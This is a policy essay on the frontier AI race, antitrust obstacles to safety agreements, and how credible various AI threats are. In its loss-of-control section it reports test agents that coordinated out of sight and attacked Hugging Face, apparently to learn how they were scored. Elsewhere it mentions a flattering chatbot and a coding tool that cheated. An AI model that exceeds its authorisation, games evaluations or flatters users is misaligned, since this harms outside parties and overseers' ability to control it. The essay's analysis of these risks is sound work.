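In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that companies are already visibly cutting corners. Companies once held some finished models back for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks. Better testing processes could explain part of the change, but Brundage replies that better processes would also have led companies to fix more known faults before release.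 He cites a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users and an Anthropic coding tool that sometimes cheated on problems.

This is suggestive, but a monopolist can also release a flawed product. OpenAI also withdrew the flattering model, so a visible fault evidently does a company some harm.

Anthropic's safety policy is a better test, because the company itself cited competition as a reason for changing it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, drops that pledge. The company argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost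 reports that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that would have let the company lower its strong default safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent ones. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones if rivals also strengthen theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *responsible scaling policy v3* that Anthropic had let people believe it was "binding ourselves to the mast". One critic, replying to it on the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way.

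Anthropic kept its existing protections, but it now lists security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves only as a recommendation for the whole industry. So the change is better evidence that competition weakens promises about future precautions than that it has weakened current ones. This evidence also depends on Anthropic's own explanation, and the company has an incentive to blame its rivals.

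The remaining pledge is surprisingly close to the model. Anthropic commits to delaying development as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a very high threshold for such a model. Either the model could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or the pace of progress has doubled, plausibly because of AI, in a way that seems likely to accelerate it further. The commitment therefore applies during a jump, but only if Anthropic is well ahead. If OpenAI and Google remain as close as they were in 2026, it might never take effect. Anthropic has since added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which is welcome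 but much weaker than a promise.

Some evidence suggests that competition can improve safety. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one in 2023. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework also commits it to a serious effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost. Williams and Freund hope this will encourage a "race to the top", but they worry that companies which copied the original policy will now copy Anthropic's retreat from it. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts that OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, even though its rivals had not agreed to do the same.

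Customers and courts can also give developers reasons to be careful. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that developers have a strong incentive to fix their models because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) adds that companies may have to pay for harm their AI causes, and that insurers might push them to manage the risk. But insurers may struggle to price that risk, as they did with terrorism after 2001.

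These incentives work best for frequent faults that buyers notice and companies can afford to pay for. They are weakest in the two cases that matter most in a jump: a rare catastrophe, where the damage could exceed everything the company owns, and models that the company never releases.

### When a small lead grows

If AI speeds up AI research, the developer with the best AI may also improve its AI fastest. Competition could then end even without a merger or a monopoly over chips.

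Suppose the leader's systems double in research efficiency every four months and a rival's every six. The leader starts one doubling ahead, so its systems do twice as much research on the same chips. After a year, the leader's systems have doubled three more times and the rival's twice, so the leader's do four times as much research. After two years, they do eight times as much.

Copying works against this. The rival can hire the leader's staff, read its papers, study its products or steal its code, and the further behind it is, the more there is to copy. Suppose the leader starts one doubling (twofold) ahead, its faster pace adds about 0.08 doublings to the gap each month, and copying recovers a fixed share of the gap each month. If that share is 5%, copying at first recovers only 0.05 doublings a month, so the gap widens until it settles at a bit over threefold. If the share is 20%, the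 gap narrows to about 1.3-fold. Copying closes the gap completely only if the rival's own research is at least as fast as the leader's.

Suppose both developers go ten times as fast, but copying stays at 20% a month because it still depends on people changing jobs and reading papers. The gap would then settle at about 18-fold. If a wider gap also made the leader faster, and copying couldn't offset this, the gap would never settle.

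Several things could stop the leader from pulling far ahead. Automated researchers might also speed up copying, and a rival with more chips could make up for worse software. Discoveries also get harder as research advances, so the leader has to make hard ones while followers can still find easier ones. Nobody has good measurements of how quickly companies can copy frontier advances, so it would be rash to assume either that the field will stay close or that one company will pull far ahead.

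A government also has reasons both to want and to avoid a wide gap between the leading developer and its rivals. In the racing model, a leader with a big lead can take the time to be careful, while a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety. But a big lead concentrates power. Making the leader share its methods would reduce that danger but bring back the pressure to hurry. A minimum level of safety that binds every developer would help in both cases, because no company would lose its place by being careful.

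### Can rivals agree on safety limits?

Companies could set such a minimum themselves, but American antitrust law restricts what they can agree on. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. As Holland & Knight explain, courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal whatever their benefits. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

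An agreement between companies to slow AI development could count as a limit on output under antitrust law, and then even a compelling safety argument would probably not make it legal. It would be much safer legally for companies to fund safety research together while each sets its own timetable. A 1993 revision of federal law on joint research and production offers only part of the protection a slowdown would need.

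Lawyers disagree about which safety agreements between AI companies antitrust law allows. According to Clubic, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies hurt their case by calling for a slowdown, when they could have proposed common safety protocols that happened to delay releases. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful.

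Antitrust law can also protect safety. Carmakers that had worked together on cleaner exhaust technology agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. AI developers that agreed on a maximum level of safety could face the same objection. Any antitrust exemption would need to let developers agree on a minimum level of safety without letting them agree to stop there.

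The proposals made in 2026 differ a great deal in scope:

- Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* relays a Bloomberg report that lawmakers had folded it into the annual defence bill.
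- Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver for coordination on safety, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. OpenAI said the safety talks it was already holding with Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't need one.
- AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, as Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports.
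- The International Center for Law & Economics recommended a safe harbour for joint research based on a 25% market-share threshold, according to aicentral, in *The "Safety" Cartel*.

Antitrust officials were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports. David Sacks called the request a pretext for a cartel. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could allow safety work and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. The department was considering new guidance, perhaps modelled on a 2014 statement that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Guidance would make talks less risky, but it wouldn't stop private parties from suing, and the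 2014 statement doesn't cover agreements about the pace of development.

Antitrust law probably doesn't stop rivals from sharing warnings or tests, but it is a serious obstacle to their agreeing on how fast to develop AI. A law that set the same safety requirements for everyone would avoid most of this problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes competition prevents any one company from being safe enough, it should push harder for regulation.

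### Does finishing first matter so much?

Jackson questions how much being first to build advanced AI is worth. He separates the sprint to build it from the marathon of using it afterwards, when accidents, misuse and disruption will reduce the benefits. The long-run winner is whoever accumulates the most benefit after subtracting these harms, which may not be the first to build it.

In his illustration, a runner-up gets the same benefits later but has 5% lower costs. For example, suppose AI brings benefits worth 100 a year and costs the first developer or country 90, leaving 10. The runner-up pays 85.5 and keeps 14.5. If it starts three years late, it catches up just under seven years after it starts. If the first developer's costs are 102 instead, it loses 2 a year while the runner-up gains 3.1. The runner-up may also have less debt from the sprint to pay off.

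The argument depends on the costs being large relative to the benefits. If the costs were 30 instead of 90, the same runner-up would need 140 years to catch up. Jackson's illustration also keeps the benefits and costs constant, so it applies poorly to a lead that grows by itself or a winner that uses its head start to hold others back. Still, he is right that a country can win the race and do badly afterwards, and that incidents can spread to countries that never joined it. The ability to contain and recover from such incidents would be valuable however the race ends.

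### What rivalry with China adds

Jackson notes that neither the American AI Action Plan nor China's main AI plans treat managing AI risk as a source of national advantage. The American plan emphasizes rapid development and deployment. In the racing model, rivalry between the two countries raises enmity. The worse American leaders think a Chinese victory would be compared with a disaster, the more risk they will accept to prevent that victory. Merging the American companies would reduce the number of teams but would not remove the Chinese rival. In the top row of the table, going from five hostile teams to two lowers the danger from 80% to 50%.

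In the collection on the AGI race, Brundage and Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, disagree about whether it is dangerous for states to rush toward AGI. Brundage expects haste to cause accidents and misuse, and he warns that a country may want to strike first if it believes a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Kreps thinks the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the greater danger, because states that can't judge each other's capabilities tend to assume the worst. Faster progress that both sides could observe might make miscalculation less likely.

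She has a point about miscalculation, but her argument relies on a fair amount of openness, and she admits that a state may lose out if it opens up while its rival hides. She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. A jump would leave far less time to build the trust and shared ways of measuring progress that her proposal needs. The racing model raises another problem, since the information that reassures generals about a surprise attack could also lead developers to conclude that they have no time to spare for safety.

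Brundage cites RAND experts who found that the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers. If China can steal the best American models, much of the American lead was never secure, so slowing down to make the models safer gives up less than it seems to. Better security would make a lead last longer, which would make it easier to give up some of it for safety.

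But a lead over China doesn't automatically give any American company time to be careful. Suppose the best American model is six months ahead of the best Chinese one, while three American developers are within weeks of each other. The three could all spend two months on extra testing and the country would still be ahead, but a company that did so alone would fall behind the other two. The country could use its lead this way only if the government required the same delay of all three or let them agree to it.

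## Which threats are credible enough to act on?

A government that wins time for extra testing also has to decide what to test for. People can describe many ways AI might cause a disaster. Acting on all of them would lead to general limits on development, which a targeted approach is supposed to make unnecessary, but acting only on disasters that had already happened would be too late for the worst ones. Egan, Michaels and Withers describe much the same dilemma in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security. They think the United States shouldn't base policies only on speculative fears, but that "wait and see" is also a bad default because effective safeguards take time to develop.

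### Four questions

A conceivable threat is one that somebody can describe. A credible threat also has enough evidence behind it to justify government action, and four questions help to tell whether it does:

- Who would cause the harm, and by what route?
- Has anyone measured the capability this would take?
- How much does AI add to what people could already do?
- Has anything like it happened outside a test?

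Testing for a threat or targeting a response to it requires a specific account of how the harm would happen. For example, a criminal gang might use a model to break into a hospital's network and demand a ransom. This scenario includes an attacker, a target and a series of steps. Testers can check whether a model can do each step, and a government can look for one to block. A claim such as "AI could wreck the economy" is too vague for either because it doesn't include any steps.

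Tests of a model's capabilities can exaggerate the danger because they usually leave out defenders, bad luck and the attacker's own mistakes, any of which could prevent a capability from causing harm. Tests can also understate the danger if the testers give the model too little computing power or miss a better way of using it.

Real events are the most convincing evidence, but their absence proves little when a capability is new or a disaster is rare. If a model has been able to do something dangerous for only three months, the lack of incidents in that time is hardly reassuring. A government can reasonably wait for a few real cases before acting on a frequent harm, but it has to decide about a rare catastrophe without any.

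### What AI adds

Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with an AI system and the risk without it. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost no risk if any library has a book on the subject.

The yearly damage from a type of attack is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage per success. AI can raise any of these. Suppose 100 groups a year attempt the attack, 2% succeed, and each success causes $50 million in damage, for a total of $100 million. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the total rises to $400 million, so the marginal risk from AI is $300 million a year. A study that measured only the change in the success rate would estimate the marginal risk at $100 million.

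Whether a threat seems credible also depends on the baseline. A developer can often truthfully say that its new model is only slightly more dangerous than those already on sale. But if five models in a row each raise attackers' success rate by 20%, the rate ends up about 2.5 times as high, even though each increase was small. Comparing a model with its rivals is useful for deciding whether restricting that model would help, but a fixed date or no AI is a better baseline for deciding whether a threat is credible.

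### How much evidence is enough?

Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the measure pays for itself only when the chance of the disaster is above 20%. If it would cost $1 trillion, the chance only has to be above 0.2%. A government should therefore demand less evidence as the possible harm grows. If it required the same proof for a pandemic as for a wave of credit card fraud, it would be accepting a much larger expected loss from the pandemic.

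This works less well when nobody knows the probability. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) recalls that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. There is no record of similar cases to check that number against, and an estimate of 0.1% would be equally hard to refute. An invented probability multiplied by a large enough loss can also justify almost any policy, such as banning AI because it might kill everyone or rushing ahead because it might prevent a pandemic that would kill everyone.

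A government can work with a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate. If defensible estimates for the $1 trillion disaster run from 0.05% to 1%, halving the chance is worth between $250 million and $5 billion. The $1 billion measure might therefore be worth much more or much less than it costs. A measure that worked as well and cost $100 million would be worthwhile at both ends of the range, so a government could take it without deciding which estimate is right. Research that narrowed the range could be worth more than either measure.

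A larger possible loss justifies acting at a lower probability, but in some cases the range of estimates will still be too wide for the calculation to help. That is a good reason to keep requiring an explanation of how the disaster would happen, however large the loss.

### Cyberattack

AI-assisted cyberattack has the strongest evidence of any threat considered here. Criminals and states were breaking into networks long before they had AI, so how these attacks happen is already known.

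The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked AI cyber capabilities since 2023. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Some of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a flaw to find hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

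UK AISI also uses ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, taking over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI reported that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model later finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

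With ten attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for a model that succeeds three times, and from about 26% to 88% for one that succeeds six times. These intervals overlap, so the improvement on "The Last Ones" could be luck, though the first successes on "Cooling Tower" make that less likely. UK AISI noted that later versions of the same model can change its estimates even when the developer releases nothing new. A government that tests each model only on release day would miss such changes.

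The ranges also had no active defenders or security monitoring. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* took the April results to mean that the model couldn't reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks. The Decoder reports that UK AISI is building harder tests with active defences. Until AISI publishes those results, the evidence applies mainly to poorly defended networks. This is only modestly reassuring, because many organisations have such networks.

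In September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety policy, and that at first only trusted testers would get the most powerful cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such a threshold is a level of capability, set in advance, at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. The finding is more believable because it restricts what OpenAI can sell, but it also advertises the model's power shortly before a share offering.

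AI seems to help attackers most by saving them time. Experts told Axios that the equipment in water systems and power plants has long had flaws, but that hackers once needed a lot of time to understand it. AI has cut that time drastically. It also helps people with less skill. Egan and colleagues note that Anthropic reported in April 2025 that a user with limited technical ability had used Claude to develop malware that normally takes more expertise.

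Attacks on critical infrastructure are already happening. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes a wave of them, including one on American water systems that used an apparently AI-generated script. Investigators can't always tell whether a person or an AI wrote a piece of code, and the attackers might have managed without the script. OpenAI's open letter that August, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months. Its signatories included AI developers that also sell AI for cyber defence, so the forecast deserves some scepticism.

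Another argument in the letter is that defenders have a limited window in which AI helps them fix old weaknesses. If so, the net marginal risk is smaller than AI's help to attackers alone would suggest, at least for organisations that apply the fixes. Nobody has a good estimate of the net effect. But all four questions have fairly clear answers, and the remaining disagreement, over how large the threat is, is a poor reason to do nothing.

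### Biological weapons

Biological weapons could do much more harm, but the evidence that AI adds to the risk is much weaker. AI could coach novices through laboratory work or help trained biologists with the hardest steps, and we can infer little about one route from evidence about the other.

Models have acquired relevant knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test covers how to solve practical problems in an advanced virology laboratory. Egan and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo outperformed 43% of expert virologists on it in July 2023, and that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% by 2025. Most virologists surveyed had expected that no model would beat a top team until after 2030.

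Answering questions about laboratory work is very different from doing it. The best direct evidence on novices is a randomised trial in which 153 of them attempted laboratory tasks, some with mid-2025 AI models and some with only the internet. The groups were about equal in size, and four people (5.2%) in the AI group succeeded on the main outcome, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group.

Too few novices succeeded in the trial to show whether AI helped them. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of their success rate with AI to their rate without it runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so AI could have cut their chances by four fifths or nearly tripled them. The trial is much better evidence that laboratory work is hard for beginners, because more than nine in ten failed with or without AI. It didn't test trained biologists, and its models were about a year and a half old by December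 2026.

Developers acted without waiting for proof. Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards in May 2025, and in July OpenAI assessed its ChatGPT Agent as having high-risk biological and chemical capabilities. These decisions concern roughly the same generation of models as the trial, but they don't really contradict it, because a developer's threshold is meant to trigger safeguards while it is still uncertain how much a model helps. Still, each company judges its own products, and a model crossing the threshold doesn't show that anyone could build a weapon with it.

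The evidence about skilled users is more worrying. According to Egan and colleagues, Microsoft researchers showed in October 2025 that AI protein-design tools could produce variants of known toxins that evaded the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders. Microsoft worked with industry and government on patches, some of which were still incomplete that November. A design on a computer is not a working weapon, and because these were specialised tools, the result provides little evidence about chatbots. But it does show which safeguard failed and why, which is information needed to design a targeted measure.

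None of this evidence comes from an actual attack. But if a pandemic could cost trillions of dollars, even a small increase in its probability would justify fairly cheap measures, such as better screening of DNA orders. The trial is a reason to hesitate over expensive measures that assume chatbots can already enable beginners to make weapons.

### Loss of control

Loss of control differs from the threats discussed so far, in which a person uses AI to do harm. Here, an AI system does something harmful that nobody asked for, and people fail to stop it in time. In the mild version, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps) goes beyond what its developer has authorised. In the severe version, people permanently lose the ability to correct or shut down powerful systems.

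The mild version of this threat occurred between 11 and 13 July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing in a cyber evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

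Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. It later conceded that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026).

There were other cases. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Probing a website is much less serious than breaking into it, and a misconfigured test is partly a human error, since a model may have no way to tell that a target is real.

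The incidents are good evidence that a test of dangerous capabilities can do damage outside the company, and that a leading developer can take a week to notice. They are much weaker evidence that a system could permanently escape human control. The Hugging Face agents were already in a test of their hacking skills, so they were carrying an attack too far rather than inventing a hostile aim of their own. To escape permanently, a system would also have to keep itself running on computers its developer didn't control and resist attempts to remove it. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents did this.

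Still, the two versions may be related. Before a more serious failure, we would expect to see agents coordinating without permission and a developer that is slow to find out. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful because the reasons for their actions are becoming harder to understand.

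Marginal risk is awkward to apply to loss of control, because without AI there would be no AI system to lose control of. The nearest comparisons are computer worms that spread further than their creators intended and employees who exceed their authority. But an agent can change its approach when something blocks it, unlike most worms, and can run as hundreds of copies at once, which no employee can do. These differences make agents a new kind of risk, even where the damage so far looks like that of an ordinary break-in.

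### Cryptography

Encryption protects messages, bank transfers and software updates. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve without a secret key. Large quantum computers could solve some of these problems, so the US standards body, NIST, has approved post-quantum standards that rely on different mathematics. AI became a second reason to switch to these standards in late 2026.

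Two findings that became public within days of each other are easy to confuse. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Experts judged that it fell far short of breaking either standard as used today, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the widely used cryptography that protects the internet. The details are secret, but the companies said that the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public.

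They had already told the US government. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" and urged the operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question.

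The two statements are compatible, because breaking encryption can expose data sent years earlier. The NSA warned, in a release quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Suppose government records have to stay secret for ten years and replacing the encryption takes three. A record sent just before the replacement has to stay safe until year 13. If the old encryption fails in year eight, an adversary who saved the traffic can read everything sent during those three years, and upgrading afterwards won't help. A weakness that nobody can exploit yet is therefore already a problem for long-term secrets, though mostly not for a card payment that matters for a few days.

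Outsiders can't tell whether a given weakness slightly reduces a cipher's margin of safety or comes close to breaking it. The companies have published neither their methods nor the exact dates of discovery. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to switch quickly. Filippo Valsorda, a software developer who works on cryptography, said the NSA's statement was "not business as usual", according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

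The companies' actions are probably better evidence than their statements. Both had planned to replace their own encryption several years from now, but are bringing that forward to the first half of 2027. This is expensive and disruptive, so they are probably not doing it for publicity alone.

How much AI adds is also uncertain, because people find such flaws too. In 2022 mathematicians broke SIKE, a candidate for post-quantum standardisation, without help from a frontier model. Apparently no one had published the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found, so human researchers had probably missed them, though an intelligence agency could have secretly known about them for years.

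The research is itself risky because a thief could steal a method for breaking encryption from the company that discovered it. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies appeared to confirm that they were continuing, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her point is more plausible because the two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others with similar models could find weaknesses too. This is also a reason not to rely on secrecy for long.

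### Is automated AI research a threat in itself?

The route from automated AI research to harm is indirect. When an AI system designs a better training method, the harm comes later, when someone misuses the resulting model or loses control of it. It is usually better to think of automated research as a cause of other threats.

Faster AI progress matters because it shortens the time between the first warning and a serious danger. If progress sped up tenfold, as in Chan and colleagues' projection, an attack that models can carry out only occasionally could become routine in weeks instead of a year. Evidence also goes out of date faster. If progress has doubled in speed, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a trial of 18-month-old models misses about three years of progress at the earlier pace. If acceleration is measured, a government might therefore repeat its tests sooner and accept weaker evidence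 for each particular threat.

In two exceptions, the research is itself part of the route. An AI system that does most of the work on its successor could pass on hidden flaws or weaken the safeguards, and its developer might not notice if people no longer check the work. The company that automates its research first could also gain the lasting, exclusive power that worries Forethought. The evidence for both is mostly indirect. METR's review of Anthropic's mid-July models and the narrow gaps between developers are mildly reassuring for now. Both routes are specific enough to monitor, but the evidence so far doesn't support treating every use of AI in AI research as a threat.

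The table gives the answers as they stood in early December 2026.

| Threat | Who, and by what route? | Has anyone measured the capability? | What does AI add? | Has it happened outside a test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Criminals and states break into networks | Yes, on simulated networks without active defenders | Less preparation time and less need for skill; the net effect after AI-assisted defence is unknown | Yes, though AI's share in each attack is often unclear |
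| Biological weapons | Novices with AI coaching, or trained biologists with AI tools | Partly: high scores on knowledge tests, very few successes by novices in the laboratory | Unclear for novices; some evidence for skilled users | No publicly known attack |
| Loss of control, mild version | AI agents exceed what their developer has authorised | Partly, through investigations of real incidents | A new kind of risk with no close human equivalent | Yes, several times in 2026 |
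| Loss of control, severe version | AI systems escape correction or shutdown for good | Only indirectly | Creates the risk | No |
| Broken encryption | States or thieves read data they have stored | Yes, by two developers, but the results are secret | Probably flaws that human researchers had missed | Adversaries are collecting data; no public evidence that they have used the new weaknesses |
| Automated AI research | Mostly speeds up the other threats; could also pass on hidden flaws or concentrate power | Partly, mostly with the developers' own data | Faster progress and less human checking | AI-assisted research is routine; no known disaster has come from it |

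## What does a targeted response consist of?

Once a government decides that a threat is credible, it needs a rule for when to act, what to do and when to stop. A complete rule has five parts:

- An observation, such as how often a model can break into a test network
- A trigger, meaning a result, fixed in advance, that brings the rule into force
- A measure, such as limiting who can use the model
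- A body with the legal power to impose the measure
- A condition for lifting it

Many proposals lack one or more of these. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bipartisan House bill from August 2026, includes only the observation. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*, the bill would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models, track how well AI systems can do AI research by themselves. CAISI could also ask developers how much of this work goes ahead without human review. But companies could decline to take part, and even an alarming finding wouldn't oblige anyone to act. The bill would still be useful, because a government needs these measurements to set a sensible trigger.

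Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, but that neither AI companies nor the rest of the government has any legal duty to listen to it.

Policymakers can easily forget to set a condition for lifting a measure. Without one, a temporary restriction might remain for years after the threat has passed, or an official under pressure might lift it too soon.

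### If-then commitments

The idea of fixing the response in advance owes a lot to Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model gains a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. In one of Karnofsky's examples, the capability is coaching a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the protection is making sure that ordinary users can't easily get this help from the model.

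People who disagree about the risks can accept the same commitment, because they only have to agree on what to do if models start to help with such weapons. Someone who thinks this will never happen expects the promise to require almost nothing, while someone who thinks it will happen soon expects the promise to matter a great deal.

Several companies wrote commitments like this into their safety policies, but the promise to delay has proved fragile. Anthropic dropped its version in February 2026, in the rewrite that Karnofsky led. Meanwhile, state laws have made part of the practice compulsory. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish the thresholds they use for catastrophic risks and to follow their own frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should be required to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

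But each company writes its own framework, and SB 53 lets it change the framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore avoid breaking the law by weakening a promise before it would otherwise break it.

The federal proposals of late 2026 would give the government much more say over both the "if" and the "then". In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other groups asked for this, arguing that the government should set binding standards because companies can't be trusted to write their own.

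### A rule for cyberattack, from test to release

A full rule for cyberattack might work as follows (the numbers are invented). Before any frontier developer releases a model, government evaluators run it 20 times against a simulated company network with active defenders. They switch off its safeguards to see what it could do for someone who got around them. If the model takes over the network in at least four runs, the developer may offer the model's full hacking abilities only to approved defenders for the next 60 days. Everyone else gets a version that refuses hacking requests.

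If the trigger is four successful runs, a weak model that succeeds 5% of the time would reach it by luck in about 2% of tests, and a much more dangerous model that succeeds 30% of the time would fall short of it in about 11%. Lowering the trigger to three would cut these misses to under 4% but raise false alarms to about 8%. Three is probably the better choice, because a false alarm delays some features by two months, while a miss could give criminals a powerful tool.

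During the 60 days, the defenders use the model to find and fix flaws. Suppose they find 1,000 serious flaws and fix half of the remaining ones every 30 days. There are 250 left after 60 days and 125 after 90. At day 60, the evaluators check how many important systems still have known flaws and whether experts can get the public version to carry out attacks. If both results are good enough, the developer can release the model widely. Otherwise, the restriction continues for another 30 days and the evaluators check again.

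The restriction also needs an end date. In October, the best open-weight models were only six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, so attackers could download something comparable after about that long, and restricting the original would then mostly hold back defenders. The government could extend the restriction only if it showed that no comparable model was freely available.

Anthropic and OpenAI have already run voluntary versions of this with Claude Mythos Preview and Astra. The main difference is that the companies decided for themselves what counted as dangerous, who counted as a defender and when to widen access. A common rule would also make rivals with equally dangerous models wait.

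### Staged release and defences outside the model

Staged release reduces the harm that outsiders can do with a new model while defenders prepare. The developer earns less at first, and independent researchers and small companies may have to wait longer for access than large partners. Staged release fails if someone steals the model or gets in through an approved user's account, or if defenders waste the time. A small town's water utility may not be chosen as a partner, and may have nobody who can install the fixes.

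Staged release also does not help with harm that a model does before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing them.

Patching software works against any attacker, whichever AI model they use. But it is slow, and some equipment in power plants and water systems is hard to update without shutting it down. A patch can also temporarily help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't updated. A government could pay for fixes in neglected software and help small utilities install them, which would be worthwhile even if AI progress stopped.

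DNA screening offers similar protection against biological weapons. A company that makes DNA to order compares each requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and checks who the customer is. This can stop someone who has a design but no way of making it. The checks cost money and sometimes delay legitimate research. They fail if the software doesn't recognise a redesigned toxin, as in Microsoft's experiment, or if the buyer finds a supplier that doesn't screen. A buyer might also split a sequence between several suppliers so that none sees enough of it to be suspicious.

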